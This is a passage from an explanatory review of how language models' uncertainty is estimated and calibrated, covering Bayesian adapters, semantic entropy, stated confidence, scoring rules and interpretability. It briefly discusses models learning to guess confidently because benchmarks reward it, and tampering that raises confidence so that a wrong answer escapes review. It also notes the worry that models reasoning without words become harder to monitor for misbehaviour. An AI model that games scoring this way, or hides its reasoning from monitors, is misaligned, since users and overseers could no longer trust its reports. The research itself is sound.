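Two other methods change the form of the uncertainty. In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) make the amount of noise depend on the input. When they predicted an electronic property of porous crystals, their uncertainty estimates tracked the model's errors more closely than those from an ensemble of adapters. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) use an approximation from Gaussian processes, a family of Bayesian models that put a distribution directly on functions. They report ECE reductions of up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion weights, using about 1.2 times the usual computation for training.

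Adapters also make ensembles practical. Five adapters for Llama-2-7B take up about 0.06 GB, whereas five copies of the model take up 70 GB. But ensembles of three adapters improved calibration only a little on the small Winogrande set. ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.247 in Yang and colleagues' tests and from 0.298 to 0.285 in Wang and colleagues'. The members share all their pretrained weights, so they probably make many of the same errors.

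Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column of the table shows the results of fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, which has primary-school-level questions, and testing on college chemistry.

| Method | ECE, ARC-Challenge | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, college chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.164 | 0.098 | 0.325 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.189 |
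| Laplace-LoRA | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.145 |
| BLoB | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.148 |
| DALorRA | 0.056 | 0.031 | 0.146 |

All the methods helped under this shift, but even the best left an ECE above 0.14. The models were right on only 40–50% of the chemistry questions, so they were still much too confident.

### Are the gains worth having?

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues also tested a model with 32 billion weights, where the advantage of Bayesian adapters mostly disappeared. On OpenBookQA, ordinary fine-tuning had an ECE of 0.022, compared with 0.025 for BLoB, 0.023 for ScalaBL and 0.019 for an ensemble of three adapters. Ensembles often gave the best results at this size. BLoB was still clearly ahead on the small Winogrande set, with an ECE of 0.075 against 0.129 for ordinary fine-tuning. Laplace-LoRA could not run because it needed more than the 80 GB of memory available.

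The standard tests may also make these methods look better than they are. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that fine-tuning barely improves current models on several of the usual datasets. On ARC-Challenge, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. A Bayesian adapter then mostly uses a lot of compute to recalibrate a model that already answered most questions correctly, and temperature scaling was often about as good. Yang and colleagues also found temperature scaling competitive when they had held-out data to fit it. Its ECE was 0.046 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.075 for Laplace-LoRA, although Laplace-LoRA did better on the small Winogrande set (0.078 versus 0.128).

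Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues found clearer benefits when there were few training examples. As the Winogrande training set grew, all the methods converged to similar results. When a program used the model's uncertainty to choose each batch of ten examples for people to label, most of the Bayesian methods achieved a lower log loss than ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers recommend collecting held-out data and using temperature scaling for anyone who only wants a calibrated classifier.

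Predictions still take a lot of computation when few weights are uncertain, because the whole network has to run again for each sampled adapter. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, BLoB took about ten times as long to evaluate as an ordinary adapter, and DALorRA took six to eight times as long. DALorRA can skip the sampling and use average values for its switches, but its calibration is then somewhat worse.

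### What pretraining leaves fixed

*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that adapter methods keep no posterior over the weights of the underlying model. The posterior they approximate, p(A, B | fine-tuning data, W₀), takes the pretrained weights W₀ as given, so it leaves out any uncertainty about them.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 1,000 questions about medicines. During pretraining, the model learned from a few outdated web pages that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, and none of the 1,000 questions mention that drug. Every sampled adapter uses the same frozen weights and probably gives the same wrong answer. The samples might disagree, but the amount of disagreement would depend on the noise in the adapter and how the frozen network responds to it. The calculation would not account for how many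 web pages supported the claim.

Yang and colleagues consider the advantages of Bayesian pretraining unclear, because the datasets are so large and the resulting models already seem fairly well calibrated. This view is reasonable for common facts but less so for rare ones, since a huge dataset can still contain very little evidence about a particular drug, for example.

### The probability of a sentence

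More computing power would help with memory and repeated runs, but a language model would still assign probabilities to wordings rather than to meanings. Suppose someone asks who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the model gives "Mary Shelley" a probability of 0.5, "It was Mary Shelley" 0.4 and "Percy Shelley" 0.1. The most probable wording has a probability of only 0.5, although the answers that name Mary Shelley have a total probability of 0.9.

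Differences in wording also distort the measures that compare several networks. If one network always writes "Mary Shelley" and another always writes "It was Mary Shelley", the entropy equation gives one bit of epistemic uncertainty even though the networks agree. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, addresses this problem.

Longer answers also tend to have lower total probabilities, even when they are correct. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each has a total probability of only 0.13. Liu and colleagues describe a common correction that divides the log probability by the number of tokens, but this can hide uncertainty about an important token. If a 20-token answer contains a date with a probability of 0.3 and 19 other tokens with 0.99 each, the corrected probability is 0.93. Other versions give more weight to important tokens, but they need another model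 or rule to identify them.

Most adapter studies avoid these problems by using multiple-choice questions. They take the logits for the letters A to D, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Free-form answers also have to be graded, whether by people, another language model or word overlap with a reference answer, and Liu and colleagues warn that this choice strongly affects the results. Zhang and colleagues included one free-form test, on trivia questions, and measured confidence by how often answers from different sampled adapters matched. DALorRA and BLoB both had an AUROC of about 0.82 on this test, so the adapter approach can work outside multiple choice, at least for short factual answers.

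Another obstacle is that many deployed models return text without the probabilities behind it, so their users can't apply temperature scaling, let alone fit a Laplace approximation. In Liu and colleagues' survey, all six methods that address uncertainty about the weights need access to the model's internals. Users without that access can sample several answers and compare them, or ask the model how confident it is. Developers have the internals and could publish the probabilities, so this obstacle comes from how companies offer their models.

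### Calibration after post-training

Even when users can see a model's probabilities, post-training may have made them less well calibrated. Developers use post-training to make a pretrained model follow instructions and give answers people like. In the best-known measurement of its effect on calibration, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that ECE on multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

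A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Pretraining uses log loss, which rewards honest probabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, instead rewards answers that score well with a reward model, and usually adds a penalty of strength β for moving away from the pretrained model. The best solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

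p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is the pretrained probability and r the reward. Suppose a calibrated pretrained model gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4, the reward model scores "yes" higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of "yes" go from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11, and its probability rises to 0.92. If people simply prefer being told "yes", nothing has made that answer more likely to be right.

Later work on fine-tuning with labelled examples shows that the effect on calibration depends on the data. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned a model on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 51.3%, but the average log loss rose from 1.75 to 4.76 because the model had become much more confident in its wrong answers. On a task of matching graphs to equations, where they could generate almost unlimited examples, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 96.6% and log loss fell from 1.92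 to 0.09. The effect also depends on model size. After ordinary fine-tuning on the small Winogrande set, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.201 for a 7-billion-weight model and 0.129 for the 32-billion-weight one. The GPT-4 result is therefore a reason to measure calibration again after each stage of training, but it doesn't show that post-training always has the same effect.

### Long tasks and missing information

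Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as web browsers. Small errors in confidence compound over these steps. If each of 50 independent steps is estimated to have a 99% chance of being right, the estimated chance that the whole task succeeds is 61%. If the true chance per step is 98%, the task succeeds only 36% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since an early mistake can spoil the steps after it, and an agent can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. Multiplying the confidences of the steps can therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low.

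An agent's actions also change the inputs it sees next. If it opens the wrong file, it spends the following steps on material that a successful run would not have included. Recalibration and conformal prediction assume that held-out examples represent the inputs the model will see, but examples from successful runs do not represent this situation.

But an agent can also get more information. Kirchhof and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that a single number, or even a division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, is too limited for a system that can talk to its user. For example, an agent asked to book a flight to Portland could ask whether the user means Oregon or Maine. They call for research on detecting requests that leave out necessary information, asking follow-up questions, and telling the user in words what is uncertain.

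Liu and colleagues describe a method that could help an agent decide when to ask. It generates several clarified versions of a request, has the model answer each one, and measures how much the answers differ. In the flight example, if both versions are equally likely and the model assigns all its probability to the right airport in each, the difference between the versions accounts for the entire bit of uncertainty. The method depends on the model generating a version for each Portland. If it generates none for Maine, every version leads to Oregon, and the agent books the flight without asking.

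## How is a language model's uncertainty estimated from its outputs?

A program can estimate how reliable an answer is from the probabilities of its tokens, the model's judgment of the answer, other answers to the same question, or the confidence the model states. None of these methods requires a second network or a posterior over the weights.

### Token probabilities

The estimate that takes the least computation is the average log probability of an answer's tokens, the length correction that Liu and colleagues describe. The model already computes these probabilities when it generates the answer, so the estimate needs no further runs. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. The correction assumes that long answers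 are no more uncertain than short ones, although a model has more chances to make a mistake in a biography than in a one-word answer.

Likely words can also form a false sentence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it.

Token probabilities are especially misleading for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged the probabilities of the final answer's tokens for one such model. The model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so it assigned those tokens probabilities close to 1. The averages were much too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but they still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method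 in that test.

### Asking whether an answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and one of its own answers, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Computing it takes one short extra run of the model, and the result depends less on how the answer is worded, because "Mary Shelley" and "It was Mary Shelley" are equally true.

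Without examples in the prompt, the P(True) of their largest model (52 billion weights) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty worked examples helped a lot, mainly by improving calibration rather than the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped on short questions, but less on maths and programming problems. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

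Models of every size were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own errors as plausible. In a brief test, a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback gave badly calibrated multiple-choice probabilities, but temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia questions, the largest model predicted this with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. Adding examples of that task to the training data raised the last figure to 0.85. The predictions were often poorly calibrated on new tasks.

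### Agreement among answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Any one of these answers might have looked convincing, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of sampled answers that match the one under test. Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy, which compares meanings:

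1. Sample ten answers to the question, with enough randomness for them to differ. Also generate one answer with very little randomness, which is the one to be judged.
2. Put the first sampled answer in a group. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing group, using a language model to decide whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. If both do, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
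3. Estimate each group's probability by adding up the length-normalised probabilities of its answers and rescaling the totals so that they sum to one. If the token probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" all have different wordings, but six mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Rome. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), the semantic entropy is

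−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

If all ten wordings meant Paris, the semantic entropy would be zero. Counting the wordings separately would still give an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, the same as for ten unrelated answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of model and dataset, using models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy over wordings. A classifier trained on the model's activations also scored 0.69, and did worse when trained on questions from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training data. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in newer models.

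A program first has to break a longer answer into claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims from them. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Semantic entropy over these answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

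Comparisons of meaning can be wrong. One model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was probably none. Semantic entropy also takes more computation than P(True). Grouping ten answers requires 18 checks of whether one answer implies another if they all mean the same thing, and 90 if they all differ. Researchers have also trained small classifiers to predict semantic entropy from activations, which avoids the sampling.

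More seriously, semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers are "Lyon", the entropy is zero, just as if all ten were "Paris", and taking more samples would not help. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude misconceptions learned from the training data and systematic mistakes in reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues that reasoning makes a model's errors more concentrated, which would cause semantic entropy to miss more of them.

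### Confidence in words and numbers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to show, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, that a model could learn to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, pairing each of its answers with its accuracy on questions of that type. If GPT-3 got 30% of some kind of subtraction right, the target confidence for all of those answers was 30%.

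The model was trained to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, then tested on two other sets. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better). The probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.37, and a version of P(True) trained on the same addition and subtraction questions scored 0.34. On multiplication and division, stated confidence was the worst of the three, at 0.16 compared with 0.10 and 0.12, and did no better than giving every answer the same confidence.

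Later chatbots could state useful confidences without such training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on ChatGPT, using trivia questions, science exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. The table shows the ECE.

| Method | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten answers that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
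| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess with a stated probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses with stated probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Asking for four guesses worked best, perhaps because it makes the model divide its confidence among alternatives. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, but on two of the three datasets, an early version of Claude had a higher ECE with a single stated probability than with agreement. Asking the models to reason first did not improve the calibration of their stated confidence.

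Xiong and colleagues were less optimistic. On grade-school maths problems, the models they tested mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but were right much less often. Better prompts could reduce the ECE considerably but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Even methods that used the models' internal probabilities were only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.605 compared with 0.522 for methods that didn't. The two studies reached different conclusions partly because Tian and colleagues concentrated on calibration and factual questions, while Xiong and colleagues also tested discrimination, on tasks that included arithmetic, law and ethics.

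Sampling several answers can supplement a model's stated confidence. One of Xiong and colleagues' formulas adds up the confidences of the samples that give an answer and divides by the total confidence of all samples. If a model answers "Paris" with 90% confidence, "Paris" with 80% and "Lyon" with 60%, the combined confidence in Paris is 170/230, or 74%. Counting answers alone would give 67%. No method in the study was consistently the best. None of these results explain how a model computes the confidence it states.

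### Comparing the methods

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on models that answered without reasoning first. Two measures of agreement, Deg and EigV, ranked highest when averaged over seven performance metrics and four models with 1 to 4 billion weights. Both use a table of how similar each pair of answers is, rather than sorting answers into groups. Deg is one minus the average similarity. In the Paris example, if similarity is 1 for answers that mean the same thing and 0 otherwise, Deg is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the same table.

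The probability of the whole answer, uncorrected for length, came next. P(True) and stated confidence were in a third tier, though their discrimination varied less between datasets and they worked better on larger models. The table shows results for the smaller of two Qwen3 models on trivia questions and grade-school maths problems.

| Method | Extra computation | AUROC, trivia | ECE, trivia | AUROC, maths |
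|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | None | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Length-normalised probability | None | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| P(True) | One short run | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, then comparisons | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Deg | Several answers, then comparisons | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

On trivia, agreement was no better than the length-normalised probability, which needs no extra computation. Every expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 0.50, so none of these scores could be used as a probability without recalibration. On maths, 14 of the 16 methods were worse than guessing. The overall ranking is therefore little help in choosing a method for a particular task. All four models in it were also very small by 2026 standards.

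### Why models guess

Even a calibrated model will give false answers if it always has to answer. Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates equal probability. Its probabilities are calibrated, but a date sampled from them is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result for pretrained models. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

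Such a model could still say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training discourages this because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0, so a model scores higher by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer containing some false claims.

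They propose telling the model a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should decline to answer. At 95%, the expected score is 0.5. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few separate tests of hallucination would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

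The arithmetic is right, but it does not show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from benchmarks, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two scoring rules and compare them. Ordinary tests also don't necessarily discourage accurate confidence. If a grader reads only the answer, adding "10% confident" to a guess doesn't change the score, so the test gives the model no reason to make that number accurate.

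### How often current models guess wrong

Some newer tests penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced one in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with difficult factual questions from many fields. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported at its release in November 2025 that even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

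Scores have since risen quickly. An earlier 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. In the current edition, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so an index of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%. For Fable 5.1, which answered 67% correctly, the same calculation gives 24% wrong and 9% declined or partly answered. The newer model is wrong half as often, mainly because it knows more. When it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

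Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon now has the lowest rate. In the earlier edition, the lowest was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion weights. A model that answers very few questions correctly can still get a low rate by declining to answer almost all the others, so the rate is only meaningful alongside accuracy. None of these figures measure whether a model's stated probabilities are calibrated.

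### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as the benchmarks do. Damani and colleagues had the model also state a confidence q, and subtracted its Brier score from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

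Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score, although it too rewards honest probabilities. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table shows results on similar questions and average results across six other datasets, which include science, maths and trivia.

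| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

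With the ordinary reward, the model answered 63% of questions correctly, but its stated confidence was useless. Its ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what it would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. The new reward fixed this on similar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. It also helped on other datasets, but the ECE there was still large, at 0.21, and only one small model was tested. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

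### The length of the reasoning

A long chain of reasoning may be a sign that a question is hard for the model. *U-Space* (2026) compared chain lengths on four benchmarks and found that the median chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones. But the lengths overlapped too much to judge a single answer by its chain's length. A model might write 2,000 words for a difficult problem it solves and 500 for an easy one it gets wrong.

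Devic and others reported that length becomes a useful signal only after post-training for reasoning, and concluded that this training changes how length relates to correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* disputes this. On a set of 500 maths problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for models without such training. The highest score, 0.929, came from a model without reasoning training. The paper concludes that length is a useful signal when a task includes both short and long solutions, regardless of how the model was trained.

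Length also transferred less well to new kinds of question than any other signal in that paper. Its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in all eight models. A developer who sends every answer with more than 1,000 words of reasoning to a person, for example, can't assume that a limit set on one kind of question will work on another.

Token probabilities within a model's reasoning may add information beyond the reasoning's length. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measures how uncertain a model is at each point as it writes. Uncertainty fell during the reasoning for both right and wrong answers, but average uncertainty clearly differed between them at some stages. The pattern of uncertainty over the whole reasoning strongly predicted whether answers to maths and logic problems were right.

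### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Altering the input can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. The scaled-up images that Hein and colleagues studied are a simple case, because beyond a certain size, further scaling affects the confidence but not the top label.

*U-Space* describes a similar weakness in language models. One experiment kept the question and answer fixed but lengthened the reasoning between them, without adding information that should have affected the model's certainty. The uncertainty estimates still changed, and some moved in opposite directions because they combined the tokens differently. For example, if 100 tokens of reasoning have an average uncertainty of 0.5 nats, adding 100 predictable tokens with an average of 0.1 nats lowers the overall average to 0.3 nats but raises the total from 50 to 60 nats.

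Anyone who can influence the text that a model reads or writes might therefore make a doubtful answer look reliable, or a reliable one look doubtful. Checking the answer would not reveal the tampering, because the answer stays the same. Recalibration does not prevent this either, because it relies on held-out questions that nobody has tampered with. For example, a hospital that sends only low-confidence answers to a specialist would not send a wrong answer for review if tampering had raised its confidence.

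## Why might knowing how a network computes its answers help estimate its reliability?

The methods described so far rely mainly on a network's outputs. But two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways, and a change in the inputs may then affect one much more than the other.

Suppose two networks sort photographs of cows and camels. One uses the animal's shape, and the other uses the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. A developer tests both on 10,000 photographs, of which 9,800 show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The other 200 have the opposite background, and in each a tree hides so much of the animal that its visible shape is misleading. Both networks get only these 200 wrong, so each is 98% accurate. Each also reports 98% confidence in every answer.

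The two networks gave every photograph the same label with the same confidence, so the developer cannot distinguish them using any statistic of their outputs on this test. The developer then uses both networks in a wildlife park where half the animals stand on the opposite background. Trees hide 2% of the animals, as before.

| | Both networks, test | Shape network, park | Background network, park |
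|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Average confidence | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Brier score | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The second network relied on the background, so its accuracy equals the share of animals on their usual background. A ranger who knew this, and knew that the share was 50%, could have predicted 50% accuracy before anyone labelled a photograph. Recalibration on the test photographs would not have helped, because both networks were already perfectly calibrated on them.

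### What the mechanism could add

A network's outputs can leave out information it has computed. Suppose the last layer of the background network receives two activations: b, which is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and s, which is 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's. The layer computes the logit for "cow" as 3.9b + 0s, so a cow on grass and a camel on grass both get a logit of 3.9, or 98% confidence in "cow". But the camel's activations are b = 1 and s = −1, and anyone who read both would see that they conflict.

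A network's outputs are calculated from its activations, so the best possible predictor of its errors from activations is at least as good as the best one from outputs. For the activation-based predictor to be better in practice, the network has to compute information related to its errors, later layers have to discard that information, and people have to be able to find it with the data they have.

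This argument may be becoming more important for language models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern at Anthropic that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less about its thinking as more of that thinking happens without words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The concern is about catching misbehaviour, but it could also apply to confidence estimates based on written reasoning.

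Another argument is that someone who knows what causes a network's predictions can tell when they will stop being right. This requires a correct causal explanation, not just an activation that happened to accompany past errors. It also requires information about how the inputs have changed, and the network has to use the same mechanism on the new inputs. Fixed weights don't guarantee that, because an unfamiliar photograph can activate units that were inactive for every test photograph.

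The remaining argument concerns failures too rare to appear in a test. If 10,000 test inputs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) note that estimating the frequency of a behaviour with probability p may take at least on the order of 1/p samples.

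Knowing the network's structure might reduce the number of test inputs needed to estimate a rare failure rate. Suppose a failure requires two internal events, each of which happens on 1 input in 1,000. A test of 10,000 inputs would contain about ten of each, enough for a rough estimate of how common they are. If they are independent, the failure rate is 1 in a million. But the test can't establish independence, because even if the events coincided on 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence implies, the test would have a 37% chance of showing no failures. The evidence for independence would have to come from the network's structure.

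### Finding out what a network relies on

Mechanistic understanding means knowing which internal computations cause an output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanistic explanation as an account of how organised causal interactions among parts produce a behaviour. Researchers test such an explanation by changing the parts.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, often by computing σ(w·a + v), where a is the list of activations and w and v are learned. Probes show that information is present but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could read the animal's shape from the background network because s is there, even though the network does not use s to compute its answer.

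Ablation replaces an activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to test whether the network uses it. Setting s to zero changes none of the background network's answers, while setting b to zero reduces every probability to 0.5.

Activation patching copies an activation from one input's run into another's. If a researcher stores b = −1 from a photograph of a camel on sand and inserts it while the network processes a cow on grass, the logit changes from 3.9 to −3.9 and the answer becomes "camel". Testing thousands of activations this way takes thousands of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output. In this example, the estimated change in the logit is −2 × 3.9 = −7.8. The method is generally approximate, but this estimate is exact because the last layer is linear.

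Steering adds a chosen direction d to the activations a, giving a + αd, where α sets the strength. Researchers use it to test what a direction does or to change a model's behaviour. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. Anthropic (2025) describes circuits as the processes by which features interact, and features as the interpretable building blocks of a computation.

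Finding those building blocks is difficult if a single neuron, or hidden unit, responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It turns a layer's activations a into a longer list f, in which most numbers are zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(Ea + c)
â = Df + d

Training fits E, D, c and d so that â is close to a, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of non-zero features small. The reconstruction is imperfect, so an explanation built from f leaves out whatever â does not capture.

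### How understandable do real networks look?

Several results from 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to understand than researchers had believed. One neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cats and cars, and became a standard example of networks packing unrelated concepts together. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire now attributes this to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that design problems made this classifier's later layers look incoherent. In an improved version of the same size, trained on the same data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the broader claim about neural networks a working hypothesis.

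Similar evidence exists for language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promoted the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the apostle. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

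Understanding individual neurons is still far from understanding a whole computation. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did, but about twenty times as many in total. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to uses that could help with safety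 now or within about 18 months.

### Could people do without the explanation?

A test on ten clear photographs of camels on grass would easily separate the two cow-and-camel classifiers. The background network would get all ten wrong, and the shape network would probably get them all right. Williams and colleagues argue that the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic methods is misleading. Careful experiments on unusual inputs can reveal which algorithm a system uses, and researchers also need to observe behaviour to confirm what an internal part does.

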